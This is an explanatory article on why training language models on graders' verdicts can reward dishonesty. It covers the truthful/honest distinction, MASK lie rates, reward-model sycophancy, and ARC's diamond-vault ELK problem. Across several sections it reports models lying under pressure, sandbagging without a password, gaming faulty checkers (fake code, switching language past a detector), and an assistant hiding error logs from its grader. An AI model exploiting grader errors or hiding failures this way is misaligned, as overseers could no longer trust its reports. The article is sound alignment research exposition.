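# How training for judged truthfulness can reward dishonest models

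## Truth, belief and the grader's verdict

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and hold conversations. Developers generally want its answers to be true, so they then train it further on judgments of what it writes. A *grader* (a paid worker, an expert, a user or a second AI model) reads an answer and decides whether it is acceptable, and training makes answers of the accepted kind more likely. The grader's judgment that an answer is true or false is the *verdict*, and the share of a model's answers that the grader accepts as true is the model's *judged truthfulness*.

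Some of a grader's mistakes are random slips that no model could foresee, but others are *predictable errors*. For example, a grader who holds a popular misconception will reject the correct answer whenever the question comes up. When errors are predictable, a model can raise its judged truthfulness by learning what the grader will accept, even when it has better information. AI safety researchers study this problem because such a model could mislead people on questions they cannot check themselves.

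### Truthful and honest

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that everyday speech runs together. A *truthful* system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. An *honest* system asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. They also name a property of the beliefs themselves, being *undeluded*. With S standing for any statement, the strict versions are:

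- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. But a system can be truthful without being honest or undeluded. Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. Its answer is truthful but dishonest, and it would be honest but untruthful if it said the Earth is flat.

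Neither property requires a system to know much or to volunteer anything. A truthful system may give vague answers or decline to answer, and a system that had no beliefs and said nothing would meet all the strict definitions. Evans therefore adds that a useful system must also be knowledgeable and candid.

Truthfulness is also hard to check, because the people checking do not always know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a practical standard: AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as such. Somebody has to decide what counts as unacceptably likely, so the standard uses a grader's verdict in place of whether the statement is actually true.

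For any answer, the facts, the model's belief and the grader's verdict may not agree. The table shows the combinations that matter for training.

| The model's answer | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the grader accept it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Truthful and honest, rewarded |
| "You cannot see the Great Wall of China from the Moon." (The grader learned the opposite at school.) | Yes | Yes | No | Truthful and honest, penalised |
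| "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon." (Same grader.) | No | No | Yes | Untruthful and dishonest, rewarded |
| "The Earth is round." (The model believes it is flat.) | Yes | No | Yes | Truthful but dishonest, rewarded |
| "The colour red enrages bulls." (Model and grader share the misconception.) | No | Yes | Yes | Honest but untruthful, rewarded |
| "The museum opens on Mondays." (The model has an old timetable, the grader the current one.) | No | Yes | No | Honest but untruthful, penalised |

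In the two remaining combinations, the model says something it does not believe and the grader rejects it, so training does not reinforce this behavior. The central case is in the two Great Wall rows, where the question, the model's belief and the grader are the same, but the false answer gets a higher reward. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not distinguish that false answer from the answer about Paris.

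### How a verdict enters training

Training a language model changes its parameters, a very large number of adjustable values that together determine how probable the model makes each possible continuation of a text.

To train a model on labelled answers, developers collect questions and label each with the answer they want. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each labelled answer. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.20 when the probability is 0.3 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by matching the labels, including any mistakes in them. If the people who wrote the labels believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that gives that answer gets the lowest penalty.

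In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. When the graders are people, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Evans, truthfulness is one of the criteria these people use to judge the text, and they may be skilled labellers, crowdworkers doing a brief task, or members of the public deciding whether to click on a headline. Members of the public supply a reward by clicking, without having been asked about truth.

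A model generates too many answers during training for people to read them all. Developers therefore collect human scores, or choices between pairs of answers, for a sample, and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. Given a question and an answer, the reward model estimates the score that people would give, and that estimate becomes the reward. If people regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their scores accurately will also score the wrong answer higher. Any inaccuracy in the reward model adds further errors, which the model in training can learn to exploit too.

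The penalty depends on the model's output and the label, and the reward depends on the output and the score. Neither calculation uses the model's beliefs, so any link between what the model says and what it believes has to come about indirectly.

### Estimating what a model believes

Researchers have to infer what a model believes. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to ascribe beliefs to AI systems, but they expect a good procedure to meet two conditions: the beliefs should predict the system's behaviour in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond in a natural way to the computations that cause the behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first condition with a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model will name Paris when asked for the capital, and it will also give directions to Paris when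 a traveller in the south of France asks the way to the capital. A belief in this sense is information that the model uses consistently across different tasks, whether or not the model is conscious.

To find out what a model believes, researchers can remove any apparent reason to answer falsely, ask the question plainly, and repeat or reword it to see whether the answer holds. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They selected multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly when the wording was neutral and incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm. They take the correct answers as evidence that the model knew the facts and that its incorrect answers were lies. The method works only if the neutral question is free of pressure. A model that has learned from its graders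 to repeat a popular falsehood may also repeat it when asked neutrally, and the researcher would then record the falsehood as its belief.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so a researcher can ask a question and compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no". This gives a degree of confidence, whereas a single reply shows only which answer the model chose. But Evans points out that how likely the model thinks rain is next week differs from the probability it gives the sentence "Next week it will rain". The sentence's probability also depends on how people phrase things and on who seems to be speaking. Training on a grader's verdicts changes these same probabilities, so they are no less exposed to the grader's influence than the model's replies are.

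**Training a probe.** As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for statements they have labelled true or false, then fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that separates the two groups and can be applied to new statements. This is the only one of the methods that does not depend on the model's output, which makes it attractive when researchers distrust that output. But a probe may learn what people generally call true, since people supplied the labels, or some feature that happened to accompany truth in the examples. Probes also have a mixed record in practice. Wang and colleagues scored several ways of detecting lies on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Asking the model to classify its own statements averaged 0.82, and probes did worse than simple techniques of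 that kind.

The methods need not agree, and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) they sometimes do not.

### The MASK benchmark

Many tests that developers have presented as tests of honesty measure knowledge instead, so a model that knows more gets more answers right and looks more honest. MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in March 2025, measures honesty and knowledge separately. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%), and neutral questions about it. Each also has a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation that a person wrote to give the model a reason to state something false.

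The researchers first give the model the pressure prompt. They then ask it the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the replies conflict, they record the model as having no belief. Another language model identifies what each reply asserts about the proposition, and a program makes the comparisons. The researchers count the model as accurate when its belief matches the facts, and as lying when its statement under pressure differs from its belief.

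Ren and colleagues found that the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2 among the ten models in their main comparison. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The honesty correlation deserves less weight because other versions of the honesty measure gave weaker correlations, as the team wrote in *The MASK Benchmark*, a summary for the Alignment Forum. They said they were confident only that honesty does not improve with scale. The automated labels are also fallible, and agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of 150 validation examples.

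Newer models have done much better. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses the 500 private examples, lists honesty scores from about 42% to about 96%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a model's release), Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%. The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged that they would do little harm.

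The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive replies and cases of "no belief" count in the model's favour. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25 to 35% of responses. At those rates, a model scoring 96% would have stated its belief in about 61 to 71% of cases.

The pressure in MASK comes from the prompt. The results show that a deployed model's statements can differ from its measured beliefs, and that its accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. They don't show whether training on a grader's verdicts caused the differences.

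### Doubts about model belief

All of this assumes that the model has a belief to measure. Evans asks whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, knows that the answer to a question is "Yes" if it accurately predicts that a scientist would say "Yes" and a layperson "No". A model trained on many people's writing may be able to continue any of their texts without holding any one of their views itself. Evans and colleagues raise a related problem for systems with many interacting parts. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat a claim that her colleagues know is false. Similarly, a complex AI system may output a falsehood even though no identifiable part of it has said something that it disbelieves.

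An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how the doubt arises. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The wrong answers might be lies, but the researchers acknowledge that the model might believe them, or that its beliefs might vary too much with context for any of them to be its general view. They think the model mostly does recognise the errors. When they showed it the solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements, it separated right from wrong with a score of 0.87. Another check provides weaker evidence, because when they extended the conversations, the model admitted error after 77% of its wrong solutions but also after 40% of its correct ones.

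On the other side, Ren and colleagues cite evidence that models form internal representations of their subject matter. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board, and Llama 2 models have structured representations of time and place. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models pass the consistency checks in MASK more often. This counts against the idea that models answer haphazardly, but it does less to resolve the scientist-and-layperson puzzle, since a model that always imitated the same well-informed speaker would be consistent too.

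If the sceptic is right, it makes no sense to call a model honest or dishonest, and a training method that rewards agreement between report and belief has no beliefs to check reports against. The facts and the grader's verdict can still differ, however. Researchers can choose questions on which they know the facts and graders err predictably, then check whether the model's answers follow the facts or the verdicts. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" in a way that suits such a test, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. In their more exact version, a statement is a lie if, as circumstances vary, it would change with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts, whatever the system believes. For a model in training, the benefit is the grader's approval.

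Scepticism about a model's beliefs can also be partial. A model may have a stable view about the capital of France but none about an obscure statistic. Its answers about the capital can then be honest or dishonest, but "honest" has no clear meaning for its answers about the statistic.

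## Why a fallible grader can pay more for dishonest answers

A model in training can follow either of two policies. Under the *honest policy* it answers with what it believes, and under the *grader-predicting policy* it answers with whatever it expects the grader to accept. The argument that training can favour the grader-predicting policy has five premises:

1. The reward for an answer depends only on the grader's verdict.
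2. The verdict is sometimes wrong.
3. The model can foresee some of the wrong verdicts.
4. In some of those cases, the model believes the answer that the grader will reject.
5. Training moves the model towards answers that earn more reward.

If all five premises hold, then on the questions described in premise 4, training pushes the model towards *misreporting*, which means asserting something other than what it believes. The first premise describes how developers set up this kind of training. The next three are empirical claims about graders and models. The fifth is true of an idealised training process, but how closely real training follows it is an empirical question.

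### A thousand questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. The grader is wrong about 100 of them, and the model can foresee 80 of these mistakes but not the other 20. The model gets one unit of reward for each answer the grader accepts.

The honest policy gives 1,000 true answers and loses the reward on the 100 questions the grader gets wrong, so it earns 900. The grader-predicting policy gives the false answer on the 80 questions where the model predicts a grader mistake, and the true answer on the other 920. It loses the reward only on the 20 questions where the model failed to predict the mistake, so it earns 980.

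| | True answers | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy, 80 errors foreseeable | 1,000 | 900 |
| Grader-predicting policy, 80 errors foreseeable | 920 | 980 |
| Honest policy, no errors foreseeable | 1,000 | 900 |
| Grader-predicting policy, no errors foreseeable | 1,000 | 900 |

A developer who looked only at judged truthfulness would see 98% against 90%, and would prefer the model that gives 80 false answers.

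If the model cannot predict any of the grader's errors, its best guess on every question is that the grader will accept the truth, because the grader is right nine times out of ten. The two policies then give the same answers and earn the same reward of 900, so random errors reduce the model's reward but do not favour dishonesty.

On a yes/no question, a false answer has the higher expected reward whenever the grader is more likely to be wrong than right, so the model can gain from answering falsely without being certain that the grader is mistaken. Suppose the model can tell that the grader is wrong on 80 of 100 questions about popular misconceptions, but not which 80. False answers to all 100 would earn 80 points, and true answers would earn 20. If the same 80 mistakes were spread over 200 questions, true answers would earn more, 120 points to 80.

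*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. One of its measures, J, is 1 minus the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. J equals the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. Over the 1,000 questions, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so right answers get more reward on average. But on the 80 questions with foreseeable mistakes, the grader accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A grader that is accurate overall can still consistently reward wrong answers on a group of questions that the model can recognise.

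### How often graders err, and how predictably

Plenty of evidence shows that graders make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of math problems, one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. For human graders, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a common dataset of human preferences between answers, are noisy. This is weaker evidence of mistakes about truth, because people can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong on the facts.

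Many of these mistakes also follow patterns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistencies correlate with the prompt's framing and type of content. A model receives the same prompt, so it can learn the same associations.

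In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest an incorrect answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The user's belief is in the prompt, so a model can tell which answer agrees with it.

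Collecting more labels does not necessarily help, because averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves those that graders share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but systematic noise introduces an error that standard training does not remove. Even if raters prefer one kind of response only 53% of the time instead of 50%, that kind of response can gain a consistent advantage if the shift recurs across many prompts. Adding more AI judges has a similar limitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated.

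Premise 4, that the model believes otherwise, has less direct support because none of these measurements of graders examined what a model believed. Models learn from human writing, so they may share their graders' misconceptions. If the model in the example shared the grader's mistake on 50 of the 80 questions, its honest answers to those 50 would be false and the grader would accept them. The honest policy would then earn 950 rewards instead of 900, and the advantage of predicting the grader would fall from 80 rewards to 30. That advantage would grow again if the model lost misconceptions that its graders kept.

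The model may also be wrong where the grader is right. If it then says what it expects the grader to judge true, its answers become more truthful, although it is still asserting things it does not believe.

### Whether training finds the extra reward

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a list of labelled answers that contains one mistake. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits every label, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, calls a model that follows the second rule a *human simulator*. In the thousand-question example, one foreseeable mistake would earn the grader-predicting policy one extra reward in a thousand. Real training may or may not respond to such a small difference.

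In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared how training responds to random and predictable grading errors. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the models' work. When the errors were random, the models learned more slowly but generally ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.

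The results were different when the checker accepted wrong answers with a feature the models could learn to produce. One version accepted answers that were close to correct. By about the fiftieth training step, almost every answer earned a reward, and accuracy stopped improving. Another version accepted any response that contained the word "python". The models began to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

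The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. In an extreme test of the opposite error, rejecting correct answers, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other found a way past the language detector, and both then improved at the sums. Rejecting a true answer gives a model a reason to answer falsely only if the grader would accept a false answer instead. A grader that rejects the true answer to a yes/no question always accepts the false one, but on an open question it may reject false answers too.

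The experiment supports the claim that predictable errors can redirect training, while random errors mostly delay it. The researchers measured accuracy, not belief, so the experiment does not show dishonesty. A model that makes up a program's output may have no belief about the correct sum.

Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found limits to how much random error a model can tolerate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% when none were. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Random errors can therefore ruin training, even though they don't reward the model for giving the grader's opinion instead of its own.

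Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so it does not find every answer that a faulty grader would reward. Egashira and colleagues found that patterns which were rare at the start and accompanied wrong answers tended to disappear. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a fallible AI judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed. Errors that researchers add on purpose may also be easier to exploit than natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined natural errors in programming tests, which accepted some faulty programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on held-out tests.

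Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which limits the effect further. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for the policy that such training would reach if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model gives a false answer 5% of the time and the true answer otherwise, and the false answer earns one more unit of reward. Training multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^β, so its probability rises to about 13% when β is 1, 51% when β is 3 and 89% when β is 5. A strong penalty keeps the change small, but any β above zero moves the model towards the false answer. The penalty protects best against falsehoods that the starting model almost never told. If the starting model gives the false answer only once in 10,000 attempts, its probability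 is still only about 1.5% when β is 5.

### Graders who see only part of what happened

Even a grader with no misconceptions can make predictable errors because some of the evidence is missing. Lang, Foote and colleagues proved a theorem about this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, the AI system sees everything in its environment, while the grader sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. The grader then compares pairs of episodes, and the training process infers what the grader wants from these comparisons, as if the grader had seen everything.

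Each episode has a real value to the grader and an apparent value, which is the grader's estimate based on what they saw. J (here a policy's average real value, not the error measure above) can differ from J_obs, its average apparent value. If the apparent value of an episode is too high, the difference is the *overestimation error*, and if it is too low, the difference is the *underestimation error*. Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

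- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the grader overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower J. It gives the grader a less pessimistic picture, at a real cost.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour explaining last week's work, the adviser knows more about it, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

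The theorem compares a policy that is the best but does not look it with one that looks the best but is not. It states that the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. This follows from the definitions. For any policy, the apparent return J_obs minus the true return J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. The higher overestimation error is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and the lower underestimation error is overjustification because J is also lower.

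Applying the theorem to training requires several assumptions. The same events must always produce the same observations, the grader must choose between episodes by their expected value (with a particular pattern of random error), and training must have unlimited comparisons and find the best policy for the reward it infers. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose between episodes this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic. They also assume that the grader's observations depend only on the environment, which excludes systems that directly tell the grader how things went.

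One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and keeps a log for the grader. Installing a driver is worth 1. The assistant can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can log errors or hide them, and the grader would subtract another 1 for a hidden failure. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention the second package, the grader thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

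| What the assistant does | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

When errors are logged, a success is worth 11 and a failure −4, for an average of 3.5. Hiding errors lowers the value of a failure to −5 and the average to 3. But after a hidden failure, the grader sees only that the driver was installed. It can't distinguish a hidden failure (−5) from no attempt (1), so it estimates the midpoint, −2. The average of 11 and −2 is 4.5, so hiding errors looks better than logging them, and training selects for it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. Logging would look better only if the grader thought a hidden failure more than five times as likely as no attempt. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated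 grader's choices, the assistant's behaviour changed at the level of suspicion this calculation predicts.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and that the grader is 90% sure a missing message means a hidden failure. The best option is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but the grader values it at −4.4. Trying the package openly is worth −2.5, and the grader values it correctly, above every other option. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because otherwise the grader would suspect it of hiding a failure.

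In this model the assistant always knows more than the grader, so the theorem assumes what premise 4 claims about real models. The theorem covers omissions, such as hiding an error message, as well as false statements.

### Changing what graders reward

Developers can change the size of the gap by changing how graders hand out rewards. For example, they could let graders abstain from questions they are unsure about. If the grader in the thousand-question example skipped 200 questions, including 50 of the 80 with foreseeable mistakes, the grader-predicting policy would gain only 30 extra rewards. However, the grader would still make those 30 mistakes confidently, and the model would get no training on the 200 skipped questions.

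Graders could also give partial credit when a model admits uncertainty. If an accepted answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.6, the model does better to say "I don't know" whenever neither answer has more than a 60% chance of acceptance. But a falsehood that the model is sure the grader will accept still earns the full reward. A credit high enough to outweigh that reward would also encourage the model to say "I don't know" about facts it knows. Scoring rules for stated probabilities reward uncertainty more precisely, but they still need something to score the probabilities against.

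Checking some answers more carefully is another option. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly repaired the damage from accepting near misses, but they needed it every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the word "python". When the ordinary grader is predictably wrong on a yes/no question and an accepted answer earns 1 point, having a reliable checker review a fraction a of the answers gives an honest answer a points on average. If the checker also deducts k points for a false answer, a false answer earns (1 − a) − ak on average. Honest answers earn more when a is greater than 1/(2 + k), which means checking more than half of all answers without a penalty, or more than a tenth with a penalty of 8. The method doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can reliably check.

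A more ambitious reply is that a grader with well-calibrated probabilities could narrow the gap without knowing the answers. A grader is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the statements they consider 90% likely are true. Suppose a model judges 1,000 independent statements of this kind, and the grader scores each answer by the probability that it is correct. Calling every statement true scores 900, while answering every one correctly scores only 820 (900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1). But the grader can also look at the answers as a set. About 100 of the statements should be false, give or take about 10, so the grader should consider it almost impossible that all 1,000 are true. A large penalty for such improbable sets of answers would remove the advantage of calling every statement true.

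This test alone would not stop a model from calling 100 statements false at random, so the grader would need many other tests for suspicious patterns. The larger problem is that people are not calibrated on every subject. If graders are 99% sure of a group of misconceptions, the true answers will look almost impossible and an honest model will be penalized. Lang and colleagues reach a similar result in their setting, where real and apparent value coincide if the grader knows exactly which policy the assistant follows and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic.

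Developers could instead leave the graders as they are and correct for their errors afterwards. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* acknowledges that richer statistical models of annotators could in principle account for systematic inconsistencies. Lang and colleagues tried this by building into the training process what their simulated grader could see and would believe. This led to the best policy in three of four settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first installation example above. A successful installation looks the same to the grader whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the comparisons cannot show how the grader values the two cases separately.

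Shapira and colleagues derive a smaller correction, which reduces the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief just enough that training doesn't make such agreement more common. To apply it, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

These methods can make honesty more rewarding on questions where somebody knows the facts or the grader's weaknesses are well understood. They help least where the grader is confidently wrong and nobody involved in training has noticed.

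### Selection and intent

The five premises don't include an intention to deceive. Training makes a false answer more probable if the grader accepts it, whatever process inside the model produced it. The model might represent the grader's mistaken belief and choose its answer to exploit it. Or it might have learned a habit of agreeing with users or repeating popular claims because such answers earned rewards. Egashira and colleagues' models could have started writing imitation code without working out the checker's rule.

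Lang and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They distinguish this from definitions that require intention, and from the hypothetical case of a system that pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to take over. Their theorem is about what a policy leads graders to believe, so it applies even if the policy has no intentions.

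Honesty does not depend on intention either. The model that gives the false answer about the Great Wall is misreporting even if it has no representation of the grader. We cannot tell from the verdicts whether the model means to mislead, because a deliberate lie and a learned habit get the same reward when they produce the same answer.

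## The human simulator and the direct translator

If graders never made a mistake, predicting their verdicts would earn the same reward as honesty, so training could still produce a model that gives the grader's opinion in place of its own. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which explores this possibility through a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. "Latent knowledge" is information that a model has worked out but does not reveal in its output, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

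### The diamond in the vault

A building called the SmartVault contains a diamond, a camera and a large amount of machinery that can stop robbers. People can watch the diamond through the camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so they leave that to an AI system.

The main part of the system is a *predictor*, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcomes look, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

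Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. The video looks just as good whether the diamond is still on its pedestal or the actions have replaced it with a fake or made the camera show a false picture. The search may therefore choose a plan that fools the camera. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. People would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

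Their alternative is to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera, something in its calculations presumably represents the tampering. People would not need to understand how the robbery worked, because the reporter's answer of "no" would be enough to reject the plan.

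The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, and people can easily spot any tampering it attempts, so they label the correct answers with confidence. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when they can't tell what happened.

### Two ways to answer the question

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend directly on it. Probabilities attached to the diagram specify each dependence. For example, arrows might run from "Is the diamond in the room?" and "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" to "Does the camera show a diamond?" Inference means using the net and the known values of some quantities to calculate probabilities for the others.

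The two nets can contain different quantities. A person's net might have a single entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have an entry for what is at each point in space.

Suppose that, under one plan, a robber takes the diamond and the camera shows an old picture of it. The predictor starts from the first part of the video and the planned actions. It infers that the diamond will end up in the robber's pack and that the rest of the video will show it on the pedestal.

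The *direct translator* is a reporter that puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond, works out that this point is inside the robber's pack, sets the person's entry for the diamond's location to that value, and answers "no".

The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Suppose the person initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a robber takes the diamond, and a 1% chance that such a robber could fake the picture. If the diamond is safe, the camera will certainly show it, so the person expects to see a diamond with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. After seeing one, they should be 0.9 / 0.901, or about 99.9%, sure that the diamond is there, so the human simulator answers "yes".

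| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the predictor | Its conclusions about the room | The predicted video |
| What it calculates | Which human description fits those conclusions | What a person would infer from the video and actions |
| Its answer when the camera shows the real room | The diamond's real location | The diamond's real location |
| Its answer when the camera shows an old picture | The diamond is gone | The diamond is still there |

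The person has reasoned correctly from what they know. The human simulator gives a false answer because it doesn't use what the predictor has inferred about the robber.

### Why error-free labels do not separate them

In the training examples, people can tell from the video and the actions where the diamond is, so the two reporters give the same answers. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and each reporter puts 99% probability on its answer. Under the logarithmic penalty described earlier, each matching label adds about 0.01, for a total of about 100.5 for each reporter. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, training then favours neither reporter. Selecting the direct translator therefore requires something besides the labels, such as a penalty designed to favour it. ARC ran a contest for ideas on how to do this.

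Now suppose that one of the 10,000 examples fools the labeller, who writes "yes" although the diamond is gone. The human simulator predicts this label, so its total stays at 100.5. The direct translator gave "yes" a probability of only 1%, so this example adds 4.6 and brings its total to about 105.1. Training now favours the human simulator. A random slip by the labeller would have raised both totals equally.

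Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside. They think careful labelling could remove most of them, and that a method which reliably favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a few mistakes. They note that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees labelling errors as a bigger obstacle for powerful AI than they do. In an appendix, they suggest several ways to deal with such errors.

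Developers could penalise an answer only when a labeller is confident that an alternative is better. The direct translator would then avoid a penalty when a labeller chooses arbitrarily between acceptable answers. It would still be penalised when a labeller is confident but wrong, so developers could also train an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and labellers could then skip the doubtful cases.

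The more examples the reporter needs, the more accurate the remaining labels must be. Avoiding even one mistake in a billion examples would require an error rate of about one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think may be achievable with enough care. With 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. Developers could also look for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers when the two policies disagree, then check or discard them.

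These targets are hard to meet. The labellers could choose which questions to answer, but they would have to recognise every case in which they might be fooled.

### Labels from people who know more

Labels would favour the direct translator if they came from someone who knew more than the person watching the video. For example, a human operator could try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer answers wrongly, while the direct translator answers correctly.

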